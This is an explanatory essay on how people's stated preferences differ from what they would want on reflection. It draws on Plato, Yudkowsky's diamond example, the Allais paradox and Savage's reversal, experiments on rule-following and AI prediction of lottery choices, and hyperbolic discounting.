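# What a person says they want and what they would want on reflection

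## Stated preferences, choices and considered preferences

What people say they want often differs from what they would want on reflection. A patient refuses an operation, hears what the surgeon expects to happen without it, and asks for it after all. A shopper insists on one camera, reads a review, and decides that another model was what they had been looking for. Philosophers ask whether the first statement or the later view counts as what the person wanted. Economists face the same question when they try to judge from people's purchases whether those people are better off, and so do designers of AI systems that act on someone's behalf. The distinction is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC.

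In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young admirer of rhetoric, praises orators because they can, like despots, kill, banish or dispossess anyone they please. Socrates replies that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, since they do whatever they think best but almost nothing that they wish. Polus finds this "monstrous". Socrates defends the claim by distinguishing means from ends. A patient who swallows unpleasant medicine wishes for health, not the medicine, and a merchant who goes to sea wishes for wealth, not the danger. Acts such as walking and sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of something good. Socrates argues that a despot likewise kills and banishes because he thinks it will leave him better off. If he is wrong, he has done what he thought best but not what he wished, even if he killed without reluctance. Polus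 grants each step, then protests that Socrates would envy the despot all the same.

Socrates's medicine example is easier to accept than his assumption that every despot has the same end, his own good, and his argument depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose a despot wants his rival dead and would still want it if the killing ruined him. Unlike someone taking medicine, he doesn't want the killing for the sake of his own good, so it is much less clear that he has made a mistake about what he wants.

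### Desires and preferences

A desire is a state of mind with certain typical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she enjoys the thought of it, and her mind keeps going back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. On the most common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A false belief can therefore lead someone to the wrong act even when nothing is wrong with the desire.

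The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, so someone can desire both tea and coffee but prefer tea.

Philosophers now have standard terms for what Socrates noticed about the merchant. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means, and an intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. An instrumental desire depends on the belief that one thing will lead to another. If the merchant learns that the foreign port has closed, he stops wanting to sail there, but his desire for wealth doesn't change.

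*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing, and a host who must decide whether to refill it. The guest's revealed preference, meaning what their choices suggest they prefer, is for more chips. Their stated preference is what they currently say they want, which may be for the host to move the bowl. Their desire for the next chip is a momentary preference, one held under a passing state such as hunger, pain, anger or temptation. Their considered preference is what they would endorse after reflection.

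Accounts differ on what reflection involves. The philosopher Richard Arneson requires thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. Imagined improvements like these are called idealizations, and which ones to include is open to dispute. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Such people have no obvious reason to defer to what they would want when calm.

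### Fred and the diamond

A much smaller case than the despot's comes from an essay about what goals to give a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The person he asks knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that simply handing over box A would not help Fred, and he gives four reasons:

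1. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
2. Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas if he gets box B he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond". He asked for box A only because he guessed that it fitted that description.
4. Had Fred known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

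All four point to box B, which is why the case feels so easy. But they rest on different facts, and if the story changes slightly, only some of them still support box B. Suppose box A contains a glass copy that nobody will ever detect. Fred opens the box, is delighted, and never wishes he had chosen otherwise. Disappointment and regret no longer count against box A, but he still wanted a diamond and got glass, and he would still have picked box B had he known. Or suppose that Fred has never thought about diamonds and asks for box A because he likes the colour. If he would have taken box B on learning what was inside, the appeal to informed choice still supports box B, but the appeal to his own description doesn't, since he was never looking for the box with the diamond.

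So what Fred would choose if he were informed can include things he did not have in mind when he asked. This is useful but calls for care, because someone else has to imagine what the informed Fred would choose. Relying on Fred's own description of what he wants stays closer to the actual man, but nobody can say in full what they want. If Nora wants a cup of tea and it turns out to be stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber, she may fairly complain that she did not get what she wanted, even though she would not have thought to rule out any of these beforehand.

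Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is what he asks for, from his volition, which is the sense in which he wants box B. Yudkowsky builds on this with a wider notion, extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. When Fred is missing only a simple fact about the boxes, the informed Fred is so similar to the real one that people don't bother to imagine him and just say "Fred wants box B".

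Fred is in roughly the same position as the despot, doing what he thinks best and failing to get what he wants. But Fred chose his own goal, a diamond, and would change his request as soon as he looked inside the boxes. Socrates supplies the despot's goal, and the despot might go on killing even after hearing the whole argument.

Agreeing that Fred wants box B does not settle what to do for him. Yudkowsky lists several possibilities: advise Fred to switch, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Several of these get Fred his diamond but treat him in very different ways.

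### What choices and words leave open

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but the idea has had defenders ever since. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck describes its core as the view that preferences are "just patterns in choice-behavior", and lists an argument from belief as one of the two most common objections. Fred's choice of box A illustrates that argument. He chose it because of a desire and a false guess, but a man who simply loved box A would have made the same choice.

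Manners can also make a person's choices a poor guide to their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who recorded only her choices would have to conclude that she prefers an apple to nothing only when an orange is also available.

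Kleinberg and colleagues model temptation by treating the user of an online platform as two selves, one impulsive and one that looks ahead. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one, even if the forward-looking self would rather leave. Longer sessions can therefore mean less benefit to the user, and a platform that aims only to improve its users' welfare can still make them worse off if it treats time spent as a sign of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues count the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That may well be right for chips, but it is a judgement they bring to the model, and no record of behaviour could have supplied it. More generally, a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited by Franklin and colleagues, shows that without normative assumptions, nobody can learn from observation both what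 an agent prefers and how rationally the agent pursues it. For example, someone who empties a bowl of chips may love chips and be good at getting them, or may be failing to stop despite wanting to.

People do not always answer honestly when asked what they want, and the phrasing of a question can sway their answers. Even sincere answers may be hard to connect with what people later rate highly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first scored how much qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity mattered to them in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of that quality computed from the text.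 Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as those measures. Concrete remarks matched the ratings better, in that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. These results do not establish that participants misunderstood their own preferences, since by "factual" they may have meant an impression that a formula for scoring text fails to capture.

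### Telling an AI or showing it

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people's words or their choices give an AI the better guide to what they want, using 267 adults in the United States. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a free-form prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, with their past choices in view and at least a minute to spend. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that these choices would serve as the benchmark. Ellis and Huang asked two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, to predict the new choices, giving one copy only the participant's first 13 choices and the other only the prompt. The participants' bonuses could depend on those predictions, so they had a reason to write a good prompt.

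| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written prompt | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is small but statistically reliable. With two past choices from the harder problems, the AI did as well as it did with a prompt, but with two from the easier problems it reached only 68%. The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the gap, because it shows that words could convey nearly all the information in the choices. The participants' own prompts conveyed less, and averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

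The results also varied a good deal between participants. Choices were the better guide for 46% of them, prompts were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Prompts did worst for people whose choices departed from the standard economic theory of risk. Such a person might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This is inconsistent with the theory, because the second problem only divides both probabilities by four. People who choose this way have a more complicated rule to put into words, and may not know they follow it.

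Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked each participant to choose one of the two AIs to make their decisions. Excluding ties, 56% chose the AI that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance.

These results are limited evidence of what people want, because the benchmark was itself a set of choices made within about the same half hour, and past choices have a natural advantage in predicting similar ones. Nobody in the experiment had to resist temptation. Ellis and Huang note that when people favour the present too heavily or want to look good, their words and choices may diverge, and their true preferences may be unclear. AI models also differ in how they handle such conflicts. When Ellis and Huang gave the models a written prompt and past choices that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the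 time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Three senses of "really wants"

Someone who says the party guest does not really want the chips could mean several things. They might mean that the desire is temporary, and that the guest would not choose the chips on a full stomach or with the bowl out of reach. They might mean that the guest wants the chips but wishes they didn't, a wish that philosophers call a second-order desire. Or they might mean that the guest lacks a fact, and would refuse the chips if they knew, say, that the chips contain something they are allergic to. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a person when another is false. For example, a smoker may know every relevant fact about cigarettes and want one on calm mornings as much as on bad evenings, yet still wish the wanting would stop.

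## How an argument can overturn a preference

An argument can change what someone asks for without changing what they are after. If Fred learned where the diamond was, he would stop asking for box A but would want the diamond as much as before. Other arguments go deeper. They can show a person that two of their commitments conflict, remind them of something they knew but had not been thinking about, make them doubt their own motives, or persuade them to value something new for its own sake. It is fair to tell Fred "You wanted this all along," but that may be false of someone whose values changed during the conversation.

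### Changing the odds and changing the values

Decision theorists describe a choice under uncertainty with two sets of numbers, one for how likely each outcome is and one for how much the person values it. They combine the two into the expected utility of an option:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, in the person's opinion, that option *a* leads to outcome *o*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility, a number for how good the person considers it. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. According to the theory, a rational person prefers the option with the highest total.

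Suppose a patient with an injured knee values full recovery at 100 and partial recovery at 40, and these are the only possible outcomes. She believes that 80% of patients recover fully after surgery and 50% after physiotherapy, and that the rest recover partially.

Surgery: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88

Physiotherapy: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

She asks for surgery, but the surgeon then tells her that the operation fully cures only 40% of patients with injuries like hers. The expected value of surgery falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, while physiotherapy stays at 70, so she asks for physiotherapy instead. Her stated preference has reversed, but the values she places on the outcomes of surgery, 100 and 40, have not changed. She wanted surgery as a means, and her belief about how often it works was false.

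With the cure rates back at 80% and 50%, suppose a friend persuades her that she has made far too much of being able to run, and she comes to value partial recovery at 90. Surgery now scores 98 and physiotherapy 95. The gap has shrunk from 18 points to 3, but surgery still wins, and it will as long as she prefers full recovery to partial recovery, because both treatments lead to the same two outcomes and surgery gives her a better chance of full recovery. A change in her values can reverse the choice only if the treatments also differ in some other way that matters to her. Suppose the pain of the operation and the weeks in bed take 10 points off surgery's score. Surgery would still have won under her old values, by 78 to 70, but under her new ones it loses, by 88 to 95.

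Either way she ends up asking for physiotherapy, so someone who heard only her two requests could not tell whether she had changed her mind about the odds or come to care less about running. Her choice would show which it was if a surgeon could promise her a full cure. If she had only changed her mind about the odds, she would go back to choosing surgery. If she had come to care less about running, she would still choose physiotherapy, which is worth 95 to her, because even a certain cure is worth only 90 once the ordeal of surgery is counted.

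The line between changing a value and changing a probability is less firm than it looks in the arithmetic, because it depends on how the outcomes are described. Perhaps the patient gave partial recovery a 40 because she expected to be miserable if she couldn't run. If she then meets several cheerful people with stiff knees and raises the 40 to 90, she has changed a value only in the sense that a number in the U column is different. If she had described the outcomes as contented and miserable years, the same conversation would have changed a probability. An argument would clearly change what she values for its own sake only if it changed the number without changing any of her forecasts, and few arguments about knees do that.

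### Eight people who seem to be mistaken

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose present attitudes look mistaken by their own standards, and who would drop or revise those attitudes under the right conditions.

| Person | Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his new puppy to be happy | Learning that it is a robot with no feelings |
| Betty | Feels strongly about a cause | Learning that she cares about it to impress a friend and fit in |
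| Cindy | Wants to raise people's average well-being | Learning what this implies, after which she would try to raise the total |
| Denny | Wants a $10,000 piano, though he knows the money could save several lives | Imagining those lives more vividly |
| Ernesto | Can't bear to cut off his trapped hand, though he will otherwise die | Stepping back and thinking calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Seeing that she loses money by trading on these preferences |
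| Giovanni | Thinks he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the cases don't differ morally | Having to give up one of the three |
| Harriet | Wants a co-worker to suffer | She already wishes she didn't want this |

Only Alfred makes a plain mistake about means. He takes the robot to the park to make a puppy happy, but there is no puppy. If someone tells him this, he will stop, but he will still care about puppies. Ernesto's case also involves a means, since cutting off his hand would keep him alive, but he already knows this and lacks the calm to act on it.

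Denny also has his facts straight. When he pictures the children who would live, he may be giving proper weight to something he had known only as a number. Or he may be giving too much weight to whatever he is picturing, as he might if a piano dealer played him some Schubert. Vividness can favour either of his two preferences, so vividness alone can't show which is the real one. A skilled persuader can also choose what to make vivid, which is one reason it is hard to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

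Betty learns a fact about herself, which is not evidence against the cause. Whether she should drop the cause depends on whether she minds having joined to impress a friend. Another woman in her position might laugh, admit her motive, and carry on. Harriet needs no new fact, because she already wants to be rid of her desire.

Francene and Giovanni each hold a set of attitudes that don't fit together. If Francene has a ticket to Los Angeles, she will pay a little to swap it for San Francisco, a little more to swap that for New York, and a little more again to get back to Los Angeles. Reversing any one of these three preferences would stop the losses, so the trades show that she must change something but not which preference to change. Carlsmith supposes that she would rank New York first and Los Angeles last, but that is a further fact about Francene that doesn't follow from the trades. Giovanni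 believes that he must save a child drowning in front of him, that he need not send money to save distant children, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. The philosopher Peter Singer used these beliefs in a well-known argument, hoping that readers would give up the second and send money. Giovanni instead gives up the third and decides that the cases do differ, so the same argument can move two people in opposite directions even if it has no flaw.

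Cindy comes closest to changing what she values for its own sake. Someone points out to her that if the goal is to raise the average, adding a happy person whose life falls slightly below it counts as a loss, and she finds that she can't accept this. The objection is to her goal, not to her beliefs about how to reach it. But it still relies on something she already had, her reaction to the case. It is hard to imagine an argument that could change her ultimate aims without appealing to anything she already believed or felt, and it is not clear why she should listen to one.

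### Models of what moved

In the expected-utility formula, an argument can change only P or U. Denny's change of heart doesn't fit this well, because he learned nothing, and it seems too quick to say that a minute's thought changed his values. Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a model that better accommodates such cases. In their model, a person's preference between two options depends on which properties of the options motivate the person at the time, and on how the person ranks different bundles of properties. If *M* is the set of properties that currently motivate the person, and *M*(*x*) is the set of those that option *x* has, then the person prefers *x* to *y* exactly when they rank *M*(*x*) above *M*(*y*). The ranking of bundles stays fixed, and preferences change when *M* does.

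Suppose that at first the only property that moves Denny is having music in the house. The piano would provide that and the donation wouldn't, so he wants the piano. After he pictures the children, *M* also contains saving lives, which he ranks above music, so he wants to donate. In this model he ranked lives above music the whole time, even when he wanted the piano. But that ranking is weak grounds for saying that he really wanted to donate all along, because it played no part in what he felt or did, and a person may have many such rankings, some of which would favour the piano.

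The philosopher Richard Bradley has compared models of preference change by what they hold fixed. In the most restrictive model, new information explains every change, and the person's underlying beliefs and desires stay the same. The patient who hears the surgeon's figures fits this model. A broader model also covers experiences that make someone more or less confident without making them certain of anything new. In the most general model, the underlying desires can change too, as the patient's did when she came to care less about running. Because the general model can describe everything the restrictive one can, it can fit a person's change of mind even if their desires stayed the same. Evidence that desires changed has to come from elsewhere, such as how the patient would respond to a surgeon who could promise a cure.

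### Savage changes his answer

The best-known case of a person arguing himself out of a preference is that of the American statistician Leonard Savage, who already had every fact he needed. In May 1952 he went to a conference on risk in Paris to present a set of axioms, or rules, that he thought a rational person's preferences should obey. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that the French economist Maurice Allais asked him during a lunch break to choose between some imaginary gambles, and that Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms.

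The axiom grew out of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The axiom extends this idea. If two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect which one a person prefers.

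Allais's questions, with the prizes in dollars of the early 1950s, offered two separate choices:

- Gamble 1 is $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 is an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, admits that he immediately preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people share these preferences. In the first choice, a chance at the larger fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost equal, so one may as well try for the bigger prize.

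No assignment of utilities can produce both preferences. Write U(0), U(0.5) and U(2.5) for the utilities of winning nothing, half a million dollars and two and a half million. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires that

U(0.5) > 0.10 U(2.5) + 0.89 U(0.5) + 0.01 U(0)

and taking 0.89 U(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11 U(0.5) > 0.10 U(2.5) + 0.01 U(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires that

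0.10 U(2.5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(0.5) + 0.89 U(0)

and taking 0.89 U(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 U(2.5) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(0.5),

which is the previous line the other way round. It doesn't help to suppose that Savage was very cautious, or that he had little use for a second million. The contradiction holds whatever numbers go in.

Savage then imagined running all four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, rather than concluding that his theory was wrong.

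| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, the two gambles pay the same if a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, so Savage looked only at tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the $500,000, and concluded that he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and, contrary to his first answer, Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

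He wrote that he had "corrected an error" by reversing the second preference, but admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers. He granted that in an important sense preferences can't be wrong, and tried to show the sense in which they can with a story about a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the bill to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling next to the total. Then the man reflects that he certainly wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, and he realizes that he has made a mistake.

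### Whether other people do the same

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested Savage's argument on other people in 1974. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 29 participants answered Allais's questions, and 59% gave the same answers Savage had given at lunch. These participants then read a fictional Dr S's argument for the sure-thing principle, while the others, who had obeyed the principle, read a fictional Dr A's argument for breaking it. When allowed to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's. That difference means little, because the experiment had so few participants and no money was at stake.

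A larger test with the same design, using 147 people in Germany and real payments, had similar results. The share of participants who broke the principle was about two-fifths both before and after they read an argument, but many people switched in each direction. Of the 60 who first broke the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's case, and of the 87 who first obeyed it, 33 then broke it. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (choosing Gambles 2 and 3). Afterwards, 50 followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse. People seem to have dropped choices that nobody had defended and kept or adopted those that Allais had.

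In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted people with their own principles rather than an expert's argument. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules, drawn as relations between coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was transitivity, under which someone who picks A over B and B over C gets A over C. The participants then chose between lotteries selected because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, each participant saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were, and any of these decisions might determine what they earned.

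About 85% of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A for someone who preferred A to B and B to C, to check whether participants were agreeing to whatever the screen offered. Only about a tenth accepted these. But accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

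Two of the six rules bear on Savage's case. Independence requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Someone who prefers a sure prize to a gamble, but switches when both probabilities of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values, breaks this rule. Branch independence, which fits Allais's questions exactly, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when a component they share is replaced with another in both. Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of $500,000, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing gives Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the outcomes of the conflicts, leaving out a few mixed responses.

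| Rule the participant had accepted and broken | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Branch independence, laboratory | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

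The top row supports Savage. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the principle, as he had done. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they don't claim this about violations in general. The result for branch independence is more favourable still, but it rests on 22 conflicts. The support for independence is weaker, and the online rows give a reason to doubt it. In that follow-up, with 500 participants, people who had accepted the reverse of independence were just as willing to revise their choices to fit it as others were to fit independence itself. Some participants had probably misunderstood the rules, and fewer accepted the reversed rule in the first place. But nobody thinks reason requires the reversed rule, so some of the willingness to revise must come from a wish to be consistent with whatever one said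 earlier, or from not following the explanation.

The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored below average changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts over independence and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if careful thought led people to revise their choices to fit the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into this correlation, and the more reflective participants may just have been more willing to admit that they had accepted a rule too hastily.

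Participants in these experiments had different information when they reconsidered. Slovic and Tversky's read an argument for the opposite choice to the one they had made. Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw that they had been inconsistent, but they were given no argument for their original choices. They had also accepted the rules in the abstract, before learning which lotteries they would have to give up. A person in that position may well defer to the principle, then return to Gamble 4 after hearing Allais's argument.

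In an interview for Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, Nielsen said that economists would have to consider the principles people like and the mistakes they make, as well as what they choose. That seems right, but a principle someone accepts is also something they say they want, and they can accept it as hastily as they make any choice.

### Why the principle should win

Savage's preference conflicted with a principle he held, and he gave up the preference. He could have given up the principle instead, as Giovanni gave up his belief that the two cases did not differ. The algebra does not determine whether to give up the principle or the preference.

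Dietrich and colleagues show that reasoning accounts for only part of Savage's change of mind. They go through it step by step, using the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning as a process that leads from attitudes a person already has to a new one. Savage looks at tickets 1 to 11 and finds that, if one of those comes up, he would rather have Gamble 3. He sees that the two gambles are equal on the other tickets, and he infers that he prefers Gamble 3 overall. The inference is sound by his own standards, but its first step is a gut reaction, just as his answer at lunch was. The inference also adds a preference for Gamble 3 without removing the one for Gamble 4, so for a moment he has both. Then the old preference fades, or he stops regarding it as his, and this last step isn't reasoning.

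Savage's first preference faded and the new one did not, but Dietrich and colleagues find no mistake in his first answer. He knew every prize and every probability, and he was not giving in to temptation. But he came to picture the gambles differently. In Dietrich and List's terms, the ticket table gives Gambles 1 and 3 the same salient properties, which they did not share in Allais's description. Savage trusted the table more, understandably, since he had built his theory out of events and what happens in each of them. Someone who had not spent years on that theory might find the table equally clear and still trust their first reaction. The car radio story leaves open the same question of which view to trust. The man cares about $93.85 when he thinks of it alone and hardly at all when he thinks of it as part of $2,228.41. Savage assumes the first view is correct, but one could equally say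 that people worry too much about small sums.

Allais did not think the principle should automatically override the preference. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, shows from the record of the Paris conference that Allais was making a point about rationality, although many economists now treat his questions as evidence that people do not behave as the theory predicts. He was concerned with "the rational man", not "the real man". He held that very prudent people choose Gambles 1 and 4, including some who know the probability calculus and so can't be making an elementary mistake. If such people consider the choice carefully and stand by it, the axiom is not a requirement of reason. Mongin develops Allais's phrase "experimental definition of rationality" into a proposal that experimenters collect people's considered judgements along with their choices, use those judgements to identify the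 rational participants, and treat a rule as justified to the extent that these participants endorse it.

The weak point is deciding which participants count as rational. An experimenter who required them to obey the sure-thing principle would be assuming Savage's answer, while one who accepted anyone confident and articulate might end up with Allais's. Selecting for prudence is also a problem, because very prudent people are likely to favor certainty, and Savage and Allais disagreed about whether it is reasonable to give up so much for it.

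Savage was closer to Allais than the story of his reversal suggests. He wrote that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that conflict with the principle must abandon or modify it. He also thought that deduction would seldom help with this decision, and that each person would have to make it by reflection. On this view, a person's considered preferences take priority over the principle. Savage's defence of the principle amounts to a report that he accepted it on reflection and a hope that other people would too, though the experiments suggest that many do not.

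People who stand by Gambles 1 and 4 can also reply without rejecting the axiom. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 wins nothing after turning down a certain fortune. Someone who draws the same ticket in Gamble 4 also wins nothing, but probably would have won nothing anyway. If the first outcome is worse, then "$0" stands for two outcomes with different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. Savage knew this kind of move from the case of a pilot who risks his life on a stunt for no apparent reward. The stunt makes sense as advertising if the pilot needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. A need to prove it to himself would also explain the stunt, but less convincingly. With enough ingenuity one could explain anything this way, which would leave the theory with no content. Savage thought that nobody could draw an exact line between fair and strained reinterpretations.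 But a person torn between Gambles 3 and 4 can still ask whether they would really feel worse about losing one way than the other, or whether they thought of that only after seeing the table.

On reflection, Savage seems to have concluded that he preferred Gamble 3, by the standards he chose to apply. But it would be odd to say that he had really preferred it in Paris, when he understood the question and wanted Gamble 4. He still felt drawn to Gamble 4 even after he decided against it.

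## Wanting something in the moment

Savage changed his mind after laying the gambles out in a table, but people often change theirs just because the time to act has come. A woman might plan on Monday to run before work on Friday, then turn off her alarm on Friday and go back to sleep, though she has learned nothing new about running. If this happens every week, her preference depends on how far away Friday is. Economists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency, and a simple formula reproduces it.

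### Fifty now or a hundred later

A reward usually seems less valuable the longer a person has to wait for it. In the model known as hyperbolic discounting, its present value falls steeply over the first days of waiting and more gently after that:

V = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay in days, and *k* measures the person's impatience. With *k* = 1 per day, a reward loses half its value if it comes tomorrow and nine-tenths if it comes in nine days. Suppose this person can have 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later.

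| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 2 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Ten days before the smaller reward is due, this person intends to wait for the 100. Two days before, the options are equally attractive, and after that the 50 looks better. The rewards are always three days apart, but those three days raise the denominator from 11 to 14 in the first row and from 1 to 4 in the last.

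Economists' standard model uses a constant rate instead, so each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction, δ. A reward of 50 in *D* days is then worth 50δᴰ, and a reward of 100 three days later is worth 100δᴰ⁺³. Dividing both by δᴰ leaves 50 and 100δ³, so the preference doesn't depend on how far away the rewards are. If δ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 72.9 to the smaller one's 50, and the person always waits. If δ is 0.7, the later reward is worth only 34.3, and the person always takes the smaller one.

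People often switch between preferring a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one as both move further away. *Motives of the Will* (1983) describes an experiment in which students and patients chose between $50 sooner and $100 later. The gap between the two payments varied, as did the delay before the first. For at least one of the gaps, most of them changed their preference as the delay grew.

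When a person plans one thing and does another, they have two conflicting preferences, and nothing in the formula shows that the plan is what they really wanted or that the switch is a mistake. Consistency over time is also a weak test of good sense. Someone whose δ is 0.5 would take 50 today over 390 in three days, and would have made the same choice a year in advance. The lecture slides *Procrastination Talk* (2014) describe present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, as a bias only relative to the standard model.

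### Fruit next week, chocolate today

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) looked for such switches among 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The experimenters said they were giving away snacks, showed people a selection of apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, and asked what each person would like in a week's time. Half the participants chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. All knew whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or in the late afternoon. A week later the experimenters came back and asked what people wanted now. Many felt they should take what they had chosen before, but the experimenters told them to have whatever they liked and denied knowing the earlier choices.

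| State when choosing ahead | State on the day | Chose fruit ahead | Switched from fruit to junk food | Switched from junk food to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Of the 200 participants, 99 chose fruit for the following week and 101 chose junk food. On the day, roughly 70 of the 99 took junk food instead, while only 5 of the 101 switched to fruit.

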